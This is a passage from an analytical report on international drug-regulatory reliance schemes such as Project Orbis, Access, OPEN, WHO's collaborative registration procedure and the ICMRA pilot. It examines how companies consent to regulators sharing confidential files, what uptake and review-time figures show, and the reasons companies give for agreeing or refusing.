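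By early September 2024, FDA had approved 101 applications through Orbis, and 88 of them also had approval from at least one partner. The others were still under review abroad. Canada had approved 70 and Australia 64. Only about a third of Orbis approvals were for new drugs, and most of the others added a use to a drug already on sale. Health Canada had reviewed nearly 80 drugs or uses through Orbis by the end of 2025, according to *Assessing the Opportunity for an Accelerated Access Pathway*, a Canadian study of faster drug reviews.

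At one letter per application and partner, the Canadian and Australian approvals alone imply at least 134 signed letters by September 2024. This is good evidence that makers of cancer drugs will sign a broad waiver covering trade secrets when it comes with a coordinated review. It is much stronger evidence than the joint advice figures because Orbis handles a large part of the eligible work. De Claro estimated that FDA's cancer office referred about 40% of its applications for new drugs and new uses to the programme.

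### Where reviews got faster and where they did not

Orbis could bring a drug to patients sooner if the company filed earlier with the foreign regulator or if the regulator reviewed the drug faster. Skerritt and colleagues report both effects compared with cancer drugs outside Orbis, using figures from the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, a research group that tracks approval times.

| Regulator | Delay in filing after FDA | Review time |
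|---|---|---|
| Australia | 395 days shorter | 23 days longer |
| Switzerland | 233 days shorter | 120 days shorter |
| Canada | 165 days shorter | 77 days shorter |
| Brazil | 90 days shorter | 50 days longer |
| Israel | 75 days shorter | 2 days longer |
| Singapore | 39 days shorter | 94 days shorter |

Companies filed Orbis drugs earlier in all six countries, but only three of the regulators reviewed them faster. Australia gained the most from earlier filing, but its reviews were no quicker. This may be because its regulator, TGA, keeps its usual target times for Orbis applications, though it says it may finish some early. A regulator that receives a file a year sooner may also have to wait for FDA's analysis, which would already be finished if the file arrived later. Brazil's reviews took 50 days longer, which would cancel more than half of its gain from earlier filing, although medians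 do not add up exactly.

Drugs in Orbis still reach other countries later than the United States. De Claro reported a median gap of 1.9 months between filing with FDA and filing with a partner, and 5.8 months between the two agencies' decisions.

The most careful single-country study, *Effect of Project Orbis participation by the Swiss regulator on submission gaps* (Zosso-Pavic and colleagues, 2024), compared 31 Orbis applications with 41 other cancer applications that Swissmedic received in 2020 and 2021. For Orbis applications, the median time between the FDA and Swissmedic filings was 33 days and Swissmedic's median review time was 235.5 days, compared with 168 and 314 days for the others. These differences, 135 days in filing and 78.5 in review, are considerably smaller than the Swiss figures in the table, so the size of the benefit depends on which drugs and years a study compares.

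Swissmedic approved about the same share of Orbis applications (20 of 26, or 77%) as of other applications (31 of 41, or 76%). Zosso-Pavic and her co-authors also conclude that Orbis increased agreement between Swissmedic and FDA, but the evidence for this is thin. The two agencies reached the same decision on 21 of 26 Orbis applications (81%) and on 76% of the others. With one fewer match among the Orbis applications, the rates would have been almost equal.

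Seagen's breast cancer drug Tukysa shows how well the programme can work for a company. Seagen filed with FDA and the Australian, Canadian, Singaporean and Swiss regulators within 30 days. FDA approved the drug four months after the initial filing, and the other regulators did so within the next four months. *Meeting report*, an account of an industry panel at which a Seagen representative spoke, puts the average reduction in review time outside the United States at 50.8%. But Tukysa may not be typical, because it was the first entirely new drug approved through Orbis, and companies are more likely to present successes than disappointments at conferences.

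### The Access Consortium and OPEN

The Australian, British, Canadian, Singaporean and Swiss regulators divide drug reviews among themselves through the Access Consortium. One agency might assess how a company makes the drug while another assesses the trials, and each checks the others' work before making its own decision. According to the British regulator MHRA's guidance, *Access, new active substance and biosimilar work sharing initiatives*, a company must choose at least two agencies. It should express interest three to six months before filing and then, where possible, file with all of them within two weeks.

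One consent in Access can cover more agencies than an Orbis letter does. With a single signature on the form for generic drugs (Access Consortium, 2022), the holder of a drug master file can let all the member agencies share assessment reports and information on the restricted part of the file, which an ingredient supplier keeps from its own customers.

Access had produced approvals for 60 new drugs by the end of 2023. TGA lists 40 Australian approvals from 2018 to 2024, including new uses, with a peak of 10 in 2021 and 7 each in 2023 and 2024. The British list has 13 entries between May 2022 and October 2025. A parallel scheme for biosimilars, which are close copies of biological drugs, has produced no approvals so far, according to TGA's *Access Biosimilars work-sharing*. For new drugs, the benefit again came mostly from earlier filing. Skerritt and colleagues report that companies filed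 Access drugs between 257 and 374 days sooner than other drugs, depending on the country. Reviews were 102 days shorter in Switzerland and 86 in Singapore, but only 27 in Australia and 5 in Canada.

EMA lets foreign regulators take part in its drug evaluations under its OPEN framework. The partners are WHO and the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland. Their experts can comment on EMA's draft reports and attend its meetings but cannot vote. OPEN began in December 2020 as a pilot for COVID-19 products, and EMA extended it in 2023 to other medicines, such as new antimicrobials and drugs for serious unmet needs.

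Companies give consent differently in OPEN. EMA's *Questions and Answers on the 'OPEN' Framework* (2024) explains that the company asks to join and names the partners that will review its application in parallel. Permanent confidentiality arrangements cover what EMA and the partners exchange, but the company files its application with each partner itself. According to Harvey Allchurch's *OPEN Framework* (2026), the company also sends the foreign experts EMA's assessment reports and lists of questions. The company therefore does much of the sharing that FDA would do under an Orbis letter, and can see exactly which of these documents have gone abroad.

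This greater control has not made OPEN popular. EMA reviewed every COVID-19 vaccine and treatment under the pilot, but from the 2023 extension to March 2026 it counted only four initial applications and one change to an existing approval. Australia, Canada and South Korea had not yet taken part in any of these. The low count does not seem to be because of the partners. *Update on Opening Procedures at EMA to Non-EU authorities (OPEN) framework* (Cherif, 2024) reported that they were willing to join but had not received applications in parallel. *OPEN framework* (Perombelon, Cuenca and Cherif, 2025) summarises the obstacles that companies described to EMA. They include narrow eligibility, unclear timelines and limited time savings, but not confidentiality. EMA agreed in October 2025 to admit more kinds of products.

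### Refusals that nobody counts

None of these programmes publishes how many companies refused to sign. The most serious gap concerns companies that never apply. If Tarnwick had decided against joint advice because it did not want FDA and EMA to discuss its cell-growing process, it would have asked each agency for advice separately. Both agencies would have recorded an ordinary request, and neither would have known that Tarnwick had decided against joint advice.

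The Orbis figures have the same problem, even though the programme is much larger. If FDA referred about 40% of its cancer applications, about 60% were not included. Some of those drugs were not important enough to qualify, and some companies had no plans to sell abroad or could not prepare several applications at once. Other companies may have refused to share their files, but FDA's figures do not separate these groups.

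A company can also refuse some countries and accept others. De Claro reported a median of three countries per application when Orbis had seven partners besides the United States. A country might be missing because the company did not want that country's regulator to see the file, but it might equally be missing because the regulator was too busy or the company had no local office.

FDA's public list of Orbis approvals can also leave out drugs whose paperwork is incomplete. FDA warns that it may list a Type C approval late, while the company's submission plan and authorisation letters are being finalised. This is one of the few places where the letters affect a published figure. The warning suggests that some companies sign late, but a drug whose maker never signed would not appear on the list.

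FDA could fix much of this with fairly little effort by recording, for each application it considers for Orbis, which partners it proposed, which of them declined, and which the company left out and why. Companies might not always give their real reasons, and FDA would still miss companies that never approached it. But it would have a count of open refusals, which no regulator in these programmes now publishes.

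### Consent and simultaneous filing

The large reductions in filing delay under Orbis and Access come from when companies choose to file, not from information the regulators share. A company can file in Australia and the United States in the same week without a waiver, if it has the staff to prepare both applications and answer two sets of questions. The waiver therefore doesn't account for all the time the two programs save.

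The waiver may still affect that timing indirectly. A company might file early in Australia because it expects TGA and FDA to coordinate their questions, which they could not do properly without permission to discuss the file. But a regulator that collected waivers without offering coordinated review should not expect companies to file a year sooner.

Review time is a better measure of the effect of sharing, because FDA's analysis can save a partner work only after the partner has the application. The results are mixed, and the drugs in Orbis are not typical. FDA and the companies choose promising drugs, which regulators tend to review quickly anyway. *Assessing the Opportunity for an Accelerated Access Pathway* cites research finding that drugs approved through Orbis had greater clinical benefit than other drugs. In Canada, Orbis applications are also expected to qualify for one of Health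 Canada's faster routes. Across all medicines, Health Canada's expedited reviews in 2022 were 132 days shorter than its standard ones, according to Skerritt and colleagues. Its 77-day saving on Orbis drugs could therefore come entirely from the faster route.

The same caution applies to FDA's own review times. The agency took 215 days to review Orbis drugs and 240 to review other cancer drugs, even though coordinating with partners adds work. Skerritt and his co-authors attribute the difference to priority review.

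Type C applications offer the best chance of measuring the effect of consent alone, because the partner receives FDA's reviews but the company usually files late and the agencies hold no joint calls. A researcher could compare them with applications for equally promising cancer drugs, filed equally late and on the same review track, but without a waiver. If the partner reviewed the Type C drugs faster, the most likely explanation would be access to FDA's work. The comparisons above group all three types together, so they cannot show how much of the gain in Switzerland or Singapore came from the shared reviews.

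## Uptake when reports go to many countries

Project Orbis has at most eight partner agencies, all experienced in reviewing new drugs. WHO's collaborative registration procedure sends a company's information to a far more varied group. About 70 national regulators take part, from South Africa's and Malaysia's to Bhutan's and Timor-Leste's, and many have too few staff to evaluate a complicated medicine alone. In 2022, only 56 countries (29%) had regulatory systems at one of the two highest levels on WHO's scale, according to *Overview of Collaborative Registration Procedure* (Azatyan, 2022).

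### Two routes through WHO's procedure

A national regulator that uses another body's reports under the procedure still makes its own decision and charges its usual fees. WHO calls an approval a registration. The company's application must cover the same product and include the same technical file that the other body evaluated.

One route is for products that WHO has prequalified. These are mainly medicines, vaccines and tests that UN agencies and international donors buy, largely for diseases such as HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Once the company signs the consent form for a country, WHO shares its assessment, inspection and test results through a secure website that only named staff at the national regulator can open, according to WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines*. The regulator commits to a decision within 90 days of getting access, and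 has another 30 days to tell WHO and the company.

The other route is for products that a reference regulator (an experienced agency such as EMA) has already assessed. Under WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for medicines and vaccines approved by Stringent Regulatory Authorities*, the company and WHO first agree on the product, the reference regulator and the countries. The company and the reference regulator must then each give permission. *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance*, a WHO presentation by Roldão Santos from late 2025, lists eight participating reference regulators. They are EMA and agencies in Australia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and do not include FDA.

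Velnorimab would take the reference-regulator route, which is open to medicines for any disease. Suppose EMA has approved it and Tarnwick wants to sell it in Ghana and Kenya. Tarnwick names those two countries and sends each regulator the file that EMA reviewed. EMA confirms that a summary of the drug's main quality characteristics matches that file, so both regulators can check they are looking at the same product. WHO then gives them EMA's unredacted assessment and inspection reports. Uganda's regulator also takes part in the procedure but receives nothing, because Tarnwick did not name Uganda.

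The deadline on this route is 90 working days, or 18 weeks. If Kenya's regulator got access on 1 March, it would have until early July to decide and until mid-August to tell Tarnwick. WHO is less consistent about the deadline for prequalified products. Its description of that route gives 90 days, but its *Collaborative Registration Procedure for medical products* gives 90 working days for the whole procedure.

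### How much companies use it

Each registration is for one product in one country. WHO's annual report *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026) records 198 registrations in 2025 and 1,712 since the procedure began.

| Products | Earlier evaluation by | Authorities taking part, December 2025 | Registrations in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prequalified medicines and vaccines | WHO | 69, plus the Caribbean Community | 115 |
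| Other medicines and vaccines | A reference regulator | 68, plus the Caribbean Community | 41 |
| Prequalified diagnostic tests | WHO | 41 | 38 |
| Prequalified products against mosquitoes and other disease carriers | WHO | 7 | 4 |

Companies consent separately for each country, so the 1,712 registrations required at least that many permissions. The number of permissions must be considerably higher, because many applications had not led to a registration when WHO counted them. According to Azatyan, companies had made 1,400 submissions for prequalified products and obtained 717 registrations by August 2022.

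A few companies may account for much of the total. Macleods, which makes generic medicines for tuberculosis, HIV and malaria, reports 403 registrations through the procedure, equal to almost a quarter of WHO's count. It has a strong reason to take part, because prequalification can lead to sales through buyers such as UNICEF and the Global Fund. Its files are also probably less sensitive than Tarnwick's, because a generic copies a drug already on sale. Its willingness to sign is therefore weak evidence of what the maker of a new antibody would do.

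The reference-regulator route is a better guide, because more of its products are new drugs. It had produced 243 registrations by late 2025, according to Roldão Santos. Her annual totals imply 56 in 2024, and WHO reports 41 for 2025, so registrations fell.

Companies tend to use the procedure in only a few countries. The 717 registrations in 2022 covered 283 medicines, an average of about two and a half countries each, although 56 national regulators and one regional body were taking part. Gilead chose 11 countries for lenacapavir, its new drug for preventing HIV. As with Orbis, nobody publishes companies' reasons for leaving countries out.

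Many national regulators also make little use of the procedure. In 2025, only 26 countries registered a medicine through it within the target time, up from 11 in 2024.

Uptake can be low even when consent is not the obstacle, as with vaccines. WHO aimed for 35 vaccine registrations in 2025 and got one. Azatyan blamed the slow progress on a shortage of reports on prequalified vaccines that WHO could share. WHO restarted the vaccine part of the procedure in 2025. The first approval took 23 working days, and 11 more applications were in progress at the end of the year.

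Vaccine makers in developing countries also asked for limited access to the website, to follow what WHO and the national regulators exchanged about their products. WHO answered that it kept the site closed to everyone but regulators to protect companies' confidential information, and instead offered companies a system for tracking the progress of their applications. WHO's reason doesn't explain why a company should not see exchanges about its own products, though closing the site is a reasonable way to keep companies out of each other's files.

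### How quickly countries decide

National regulators often miss the 90-day target. For prequalified products, they met it in 58% of registrations in 2023, 69% in 2024 and 53% in 2025. On the reference-regulator route, the share rose from 35% to 46% and then to 67%.

Companies wait longer than these percentages suggest, because the target counts only the regulator's time. Roldão Santos also gives median times that include the company's time, such as time spent answering questions. On the reference-regulator route, the median fell from 131 working days in 2023 to 121 in 2024 and 111 in 2025, which is still about five months. She reports that most national regulators estimate the procedure saves 180 days compared with their ordinary one. That estimate would be more convincing if WHO had compared similar products inside and outside the procedure.

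Lenacapavir is WHO's best example of what shared reports can do. Zambia approved it on 4 November 2025 after 12 working days of review, and Zimbabwe approved it later, after a review of 18 working days. Botswana, Malawi, Rwanda and Tanzania also approved it before the end of the year. These approvals probably helped raise the 2025 share for the reference-regulator route, but it would have been above half even without them.

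Much of the work on lenacapavir was done before the timed review began. Gilead, EMA and WHO had been planning the applications since the second quarter of 2024. EMA had also reviewed the drug under a scheme for medicines intended for use outside the European Union, in which regulators from the target countries can take part. In South Africa, Gilead instead applied under the ordinary national procedure, in March 2025, while EMA was still reviewing the drug. South Africa approved it at the end of October, days before Zambia. The procedure Zambia used saved its regulator months of work, but patients there did not get an approved drug any sooner than patients in South Africa.

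### Manufacturing secrets in front of eight regulators

The International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities (ICMRA), which includes EMA, FDA and their main counterparts, tried sharing on a much smaller scale. Its pilot covered changes to how a company makes an approved drug, such as adding a factory. A company normally needs separate permission in each market for such a change, and introducing it worldwide can take several years. The files are mostly manufacturing information, the kind of confidential information that US law protects most strongly, so the pilot was a demanding test of companies' willingness to consent.

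ICMRA received 14 proposals between July 2022 and the end of its pilot in May 2024 (ICMRA, 2025). It accepted six, mainly for their likely effect on the supply of important medicines, but one company withdrew before filing. For each of the remaining five, the company sent the same technical file to every regulator that would decide on the change. These regulators assessed it separately, then met to agree on a common list of questions, which a lead regulator sent to the company. The regulators aimed to finish within 120 days.

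Other regulators could attend as observers. The company had to sign a separate authorisation letter for every regulator involved, including observers. These letters let the regulators exchange trade secrets about the product and its manufacture.

| Company | Regulators deciding | Regulators observing | Letters required |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Gilead | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Merck KGaA | 5 | 3 | 8 |
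| MSD | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Roche | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All five | 17 | 11 | 28 |

The 11 letters for observers are the most striking result on consent, because an observer had no application to decide and so could not give the company an approval in return for access to its manufacturing secrets. The letters removed the legal obstacle to sharing, but some observers still saw less than the letters allowed. They told ICMRA that they had not received the application documents or the companies' answers, partly because companies had not filed with them and partly because of problems with the shared website.

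The reviews took between 105 and 122 days, so one narrowly missed the target. In three cases, all the regulators decided on the same day. In the other two, the decisions came within 2 and 12 days of each other. The regulators agreed on 73 of their 83 technical questions (88%), and their discussions cut the total number of questions by about a quarter. Japan's regulator usually takes 12 months to review changes of this kind to biological drugs, so it shortened its review the most to fit the common schedule.

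All five companies said they would take part again. The regulators were a little less keen, and estimated that a joint assessment took them roughly twice as long as an ordinary one. ICMRA reported no confidentiality problems during the reviews, but it had considered existing confidentiality agreements between regulators when choosing applications and participants. It accepted that requiring such agreements could exclude some regions in future.

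The pilot's success did not immediately attract many companies. ICMRA extended it to the end of 2025 and was seeking new applications, according to GMP Publishing's *ICMRA*. In *ICMRA collaborative assessment pilots*, Kotzagiorgis listed concerns that might be holding companies back, including delay, extra questions and a lack of obvious benefit. His list does not include confidentiality, but it is an EMA official's view of companies, which may have reasons that ICMRA doesn't know about.

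### Devices and diagnostic tests

WHO's procedure for diagnostic tests works much like its route for prequalified medicines. Registrations rose from 7 in 2023 to 36 in 2024 and 38 in 2025. Prat (2026), in *World Health Organization Update*, puts the 2025 figure at 41 and the median time at 71 days. WHO plans to extend the procedure to other medical devices that experienced regulators have assessed.

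Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit of how a company designs and makes its devices replaces separate inspections for Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The manufacturer pays a private auditing organisation to carry out the audit. The auditor then gives the regulators a report with attachments, which may include a list of critical suppliers. According to FDA, the auditor also shares its reports of failures to meet the requirements, even those the manufacturer has not yet corrected.

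A manufacturer has some control over which countries' rules the audit covers. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) explains that the auditor looks at where the company sells its devices, intends to sell them or has registered them. A company with no sales, sales plans or registrations in Brazil can therefore avoid an audit against Brazilian requirements.

It is less clear whether that company can also keep the report from Brazil's regulator. FDA says each participating regulator may use the report for its own decisions, including enforcement, and does not limit this to regulators in the company's markets. IMDRF, the international forum of device regulators that designed the audit model, likewise says the reports are submitted to "Regulatory Authorities" in general. This wording suggests that all five regulators can see a report, but neither it nor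 the rule on the audit's scope settles the question. In countries where the company does sell its devices, withholding the report would defeat the audit's purpose, because the regulator would have nothing to use in place of its own inspection.

Participation in the audit programme would be a poor measure of consent. The regulators do not publish a list of participating manufacturers. Sunflare's *What is MDSAP?*, a guide from a company that sells regulatory services, describes the audit as optional in every participating country except Canada. A manufacturer may therefore join because it wants to sell in Canada, regardless of its views on sharing the report with the other four countries' regulators.

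The United States and Japan have worked together on heart and blood-vessel devices since December 2003, under the name "Harmonization by Doing". They wanted companies to run one clinical trial for both countries instead of two. In a pilot from 2009 to 2012, developers could submit trial plans and data for joint review by FDA and the Japanese regulators, according to FDA's *U.S.-Japan Regulatory Collaboration*. The Gray Sheet's *U.S., Japan Regulators Begin Collaborative Review Pilot With Femoral Stents* reports that the pilot began with two devices, one made in each country. The Japanese company Terumo took part with a stent for an artery in the thigh.

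FDA credits the joint reviews with more robust trials and more diverse groups of patients. Its accounts of the projects, including FDA's *Japan*, don't give the number of companies that joined or the terms of any consent they signed. If a company gave both regulators the same trial data, FDA would have had less to send, so a waiver may have mattered less than it does in Orbis.

### Choosing countries or accepting the whole list

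A company using WHO's procedure chooses which countries receive its information, whereas a company seeking joint advice from EMA and FDA has no such choice. In the ICMRA pilot, the company could propose regulators and ICMRA considered its wishes, but the company had to sign consent for every regulator on the final list.

WHO has 1,712 registrations, while EMA and FDA completed 22 joint advice procedures in five years and ICMRA completed five reviews. This gap is not strong evidence that choice increases uptake, because the programmes differ in much more than consent. ICMRA originally planned to take only three applications, and many products do not qualify for joint advice. WHO's procedure has run for over a decade, and its total counts a medicine ten times if ten countries approve it.

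Counting regulators per product reverses the result. Companies in the ICMRA pilot consented to share files with an average of 5.6 regulators each, compared with about two and a half registrations per medicine under WHO's procedure in 2022. This comparison is unfair too, because the pilot's participants were five large companies that had volunteered, and most of the recipients were regulators they already dealt with.

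Other programmes also show no clear advantage for either model. Companies choose the foreign partners in EMA's OPEN framework, yet few have used it since the pandemic. By contrast, one signature on WHO's pandemic consent form covered every country in COVAX. Azatyan reports that 101 of 145 countries cleared AstraZeneca's vaccine for use or import within 15 days of WHO's emergency listing in February 2021. The emergency probably explains most of that speed, and the figure doesn't measure how willing companies were to sign.

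The uptake figures therefore don't support one model over the other. Uptake seems to depend more on what a company gets for signing. Macleods gained access to donor-funded markets, and the companies in the ICMRA pilot got several decisions at almost the same time.

There is still a good argument for letting companies choose which regulators receive a file when the list is long. Under an all-or-nothing rule, one unacceptable recipient keeps the file from everyone else. If a company had a 2% chance of objecting to any given regulator, and each objection were independent of the others, it would accept both regulators on a list of two about 96% of the time, but all 69 on WHO's list only about 25% of the time. Real objections are probably not independent, since a company that distrusts one small agency may distrust others like it, so the true drop could be smaller.

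The drawbacks of letting companies choose countries are that they have to fill in a form for each one, and that a country few companies choose gets little from the procedure. WHO could find out how much companies value the choice by adding a box for "all participating countries" to its consent form and publishing how many companies tick it.

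## Why companies say they agree or refuse

Few companies have publicly explained why they signed or refused to sign a waiver. Most of the evidence comes from comments on FDA's draft rules, papers by trade federations, and surveys that asked about joint reviews in general rather than about consent.

### What companies told FDA

FDA's 1992 proposal to let foreign officials see confidential files drew 22 comments, including 15 from manufacturers and three from manufacturers' associations, according to Pink Sheet. Some commenters thought the rule unnecessary, and FDA responded by pointing to the uneven approval times of Neupogen and Proleukin. Others asked FDA to share files only with countries whose approval process resembled its own, or to publish a list of governments it considered fit to receive them.

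FDA declined both requests when it issued the rule in 1993. It later recalled thinking that a list would not be useful, because it would decide each case separately and no country would receive files automatically. Instead, it assured companies that it would ask for their written permission first in most cases. It also said it would turn away a foreign agency that had neither data nor expertise to contribute to a review, unless that agency wanted the information for law enforcement, and would stop working with any government that broke its promise of secrecy.

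Companies' objections are clearer in the next round, which ended in 1995, when FDA extended similar rules to US state governments and to its own draft documents. In ten of the 20 comments FDA received, nine states and one foreign country supported the proposal. In the other ten, firms and individual citizens opposed it. Only five of the ten opponents thought the safeguards against leaks were too weak, while the other five objected to FDA keeping anything from the public.

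Four commenters said that foreign governments might use a company's information to help their own industries. Three said that FDA could not rule out leaks or act effectively against a foreign official who leaked. Two called the recipient's written statement "wholly inadequate" because FDA has no control over those officials. One wanted FDA to share only with countries that protect intellectual property to the standard of US trade agreements. If FDA was unsure whether a country met that standard, this commenter wanted it to ask the company about its own experience there.

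FDA replied that it knew of no misuse or unauthorised disclosure since 1993. That was only two years' experience, FDA did not say how many files it had sent, and a company might never learn how a foreign rival got its process. FDA also pointed out that a company can seek a legal remedy by petitioning the US Trade Representative, who may act against a foreign government's unjustifiable practices if they burden American commerce. This is a remote prospect for a company, which would have to persuade its own government to start a trade dispute. Winning the dispute would not make the process secret again.

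The most direct statement about consent comes from a comment on the rule that let FDA share files with international organisations. The commenter asked how FDA would enforce a confidentiality agreement with such an organisation, and said the answer would affect a sponsor's willingness to consent (FDA, 2000). Another commenter argued that the countries most likely to depend on international organisations in a health crisis often lack laws protecting intellectual property, so routine sharing would lead to routine abuse and benefit only foreign competitors.

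FDA told the commenter that it had never proposed to share confidential information routinely. It also cited Article 39.3 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS), which requires governments to protect undisclosed test data against unfair commercial use. On enforcement, FDA repeated its threat to end cooperation and said that a company could sue an organisation unless the President had granted that organisation legal immunity. WHO, the organisation most likely to ask for a file, has that immunity, so companies could not use this remedy against it.

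Fear of leaks and weak legal protection abroad are documented reasons for hesitating, but it is harder to say how common these concerns were among companies. FDA summarised the comments without naming who sent them, and its 1995 description of the opponents did not separate firms from citizens.

### The search for a standing consent

FDA also complained about the work of asking for consent every time. Pink Sheet's *FDA May Seek Blanket Consent Of Industry For Release Of Trade Secret* reports that Merton Smith, FDA's associate director for international agreements, raised the problem at a public meeting on 8 December and said the agency was looking for alternatives to case-by-case consent for sharing confidential commercial information and trade secrets with foreign governments.

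The trade-press item gives no year, but the year was almost certainly 1999. FDA's *Mutual recognition agreements* (1999) announced a public meeting for 8 December 1999 on the agreement under which the United States and the European Union would rely on each other's factory inspections. Henrikson's *Mutual Recognition Agreement Explained Publicly*, an article in the newsletter of FDA's drug centre, also describes an 8 December meeting on the agreement. The subject also fits, because inspection reports contain a lot of manufacturing detail, and at the time FDA could not send trade secrets to a foreign government without the company's signature.

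FDA does not seem to have obtained a general standing consent. In March 2000 it still described its disclosures to foreign governments as case by case. Its model letter remains case by case, and the PEPFAR letter covers only one programme. For factory inspections, the 2012 law on trade secrets eventually did much of what Smith may have hoped companies would do by letter.

There is no record of how companies answered, or even of whether FDA formally asked them, so it would be wrong to count this as a refusal by industry. FDA may have dropped the idea itself. The idea would have been hard to reconcile with an assurance FDA gave in 1995 to a commenter who wanted each authorisation to cover only the request for which the company gave it. FDA agreed, at least for sharing with US states, and said that one authorisation would not automatically extend to the next official who asked.

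A company would also have had an obvious reason to refuse, because signing for all its future products would mean giving up the chance to consider who was asking, what the file contained and what the company would get in return. No company made this argument to FDA in the surviving accounts, so it is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

### What companies want in return

One of the clearest accounts of why companies take part in shared reviews comes from a survey about ZaZiBoNa, a southern African scheme in which regulators from sixteen countries assess applications jointly and then make their own decisions. In *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative*, Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues (2022) sent a questionnaire to the 23 companies they identified as having applied between 2017 and 2021, asking about the scheme's benefits,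 its problems and how to improve it. Nineteen companies answered in September 2021: fifteen foreign makers of generics, one local maker of generics and three companies that had developed new medicines.

Sixteen of the 19 said they saved time and resources because several countries sent the same list of questions, so they could prepare one set of answers. Fourteen valued having to compile only one main file. Thirteen mentioned reaching several markets at once, and 11 said approval came faster than through the individual countries. Some companies thought the scheme's usual 12 months was no faster than what certain countries now managed alone.

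Sixteen also named information sharing among regulators as a benefit of the scheme. But all of these companies had already chosen to apply, and most sold generics, whose files hold fewer valuable secrets than the file on a new antibody.

Makers of new drugs give similar reasons, though with fewer numbers. The National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020), an American study of how regulators use each other's work, draws on sessions held between April and August 2019, where regulators, companies and patient groups discussed the benefits and difficulties of such arrangements. The study does not count how many companies held each view, but it reports that industry values cooperation because it makes clearer what a company must supply to win approval in several places. This finding is the closest there is to documentation that companies want consistent advice.

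Industry also wanted regulators to share more work after a drug's first approval, because reviews of product changes were backlogged. Fewer inspections would also save companies money. The European industry federation EFPIA estimates that one inspection takes a regulator about 16 person-days and the company about 160, and costs the company €352,000. The European Commission expected the agreement with the United States to spare 100 inspections there by the end of 2019. At EFPIA's rate, companies would save about €35 million, even if none of their drugs reached patients any sooner. The National Academies caution that nobody can know whether such gains have occurred until someone evaluates the arrangements.

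More recent evidence comes from pilots in which other regulators used EMA's assessments to decide on changes to approved drugs, mostly quality changes linked to supply. According to EMA, 9 pilots were complete and 8 were under way by the end of 2025, and 27 more have started or will start in 2026. Early findings include less work for the regulators and high trust in EMA's reports. The growth in pilots suggests that companies found the first ones worthwhile, although EFPIA, their own federation, collected the data.

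An older case shows how limits on sharing between regulators could delay a company's product. In 1991, FDA and its Canadian counterpart were both reviewing Videx, Bristol-Myers Squibb's drug ddI. Pink Sheet reported that FDA's disclosure rules hindered the exchange of important information and could have held up approval. The two governments worked around the rules with special one-time agreements and approved the drug simultaneously that October. There is no account of what Bristol-Myers Squibb thought of the exchange, but it probably welcomed the outcome.

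### Conditions and misgivings

IFPMA, the international federation that represents companies developing new medicines, supports reliance and accepts that regulators need each other's reports. Its *The role of assessment reports in enabling regulatory reliance* (2025) calls sharing these reports a key enabler of reliance, because they set out the reasoning and evidence behind a decision.

IFPMA, the international drug industry federation, sets out its conditions for sharing in *Best practices for unilateral reliance for initial marketing authorization and post-approval changes* (December 2025). The receiving regulator should have strong systems for handling confidential information and protecting intellectual property. It should use a non-public assessment report only if there is no public version or it finds the public version insufficient. One final report from one experienced regulator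 should be enough. In exchange, companies want a decision on a new drug within 90 days and on a major change to an approved one within 30.

If regulators followed this order, they would need fewer waivers, because the confidential passages have already been removed from the public report. IFPMA's request for secure handling is also a modern version of the 1990s worry about leaks. The federation expects clear confidentiality arrangements to lead more companies to take part, which implies that the lack of them keeps some away, but it gives no figures.

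Companies and regulators may also disagree about what a company has agreed to share. IFPMA (2019) reported that its members had encountered misunderstandings about what information they could provide and how much of a report would be redacted. Laws and practices differ so much that there is no common definition of an "unredacted" report. A company might therefore refuse a request it would have accepted if both sides had used the same definition.

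Companies may also fear that one regulator's doubts will spread to others. Suppose FDA's reviewers suspect that velnorimab harms the liver, and Swissmedic would not have noticed the problem or would have judged it minor. If FDA shared its draft, Tarnwick could lose its Swiss approval, or at least face months of extra questions. Companies rarely say this in public, perhaps because it sounds as if they want to keep bad news from a regulator. Manufacturers that have used a joint review scheme in West Africa name a similar drawback, which is that a product the joint review rejects loses access to every member state because the company can no longer apply to the countries one by one.

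That complaint concerns a joint decision, whereas in Project Orbis or WHO's procedure each regulator still decides for itself. The fear that a shared report alone will spread doubts is therefore mostly inferred. IFPMA prefers final reports, which would reduce the risk because a draft may contain worries that the company later resolves, but IFPMA does not give that as its reason. Spreading doubts often benefits patients. If the liver problem is real, Swissmedic ought to know about it, and a company cannot reasonably expect regulators to share only the favourable parts of their reasoning.

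Differences between versions of a product make shared reports harder to use. The drug sold in Kenya may come from a different factory than the one sold in Germany, or need extra data on how it keeps in a hot climate, so the receiving regulator must work out how much of the foreign report applies. IFPMA argues that small differences between files should not prevent reliance, and has written a template on which companies can declare them. It also wants regulators to accept different manufacturing sites if the company justifies them. IFPMA's position is evidence that differing versions hinder the use of shared reports, but it is an inference that a company would withhold a waiver for this reason. The company might see little point in sharing a report on the wrong factory, or might prefer not to invite questions about why the factories differ.

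Extra work is much better documented. In the southern African survey, 18 of the 19 companies complained that they could not submit and track applications in one place. Fifteen could not find enough information about the process, and 11 objected to different labelling rules. Some resented filling in both WHO's forms and national ones. Ten said they had little motivation to use the scheme because other routes were now faster. Sithole and colleagues report no complaints about leaks.

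The two sets of evidence come from different questions, so they don't show that companies have stopped worrying about leaks and now worry about paperwork. FDA asked for comments on a rule about confidentiality, so it heard mainly about confidentiality. The southern African questionnaire went to the employees who handle the applications, who would naturally think of forms and deadlines, and it left out every company that had decided not to apply. A fair test would ask both groups the same question and include companies that stayed away.

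### Refusing without saying no

None of these comments, surveys and position papers names a company that refused to sign a waiver, but that does not mean refusals are rare. Before a drug is approved, even the existence of an application may be confidential, so FDA could not always announce that a company had refused. The company has no reason to announce a refusal either.

FDA said in 1995 that almost all its disclosures had the company's knowledge and consent. That doesn't show how often companies refused, because the statement covers only disclosures that took place. If a company refused and FDA withheld its file as a result, the case would not be counted.

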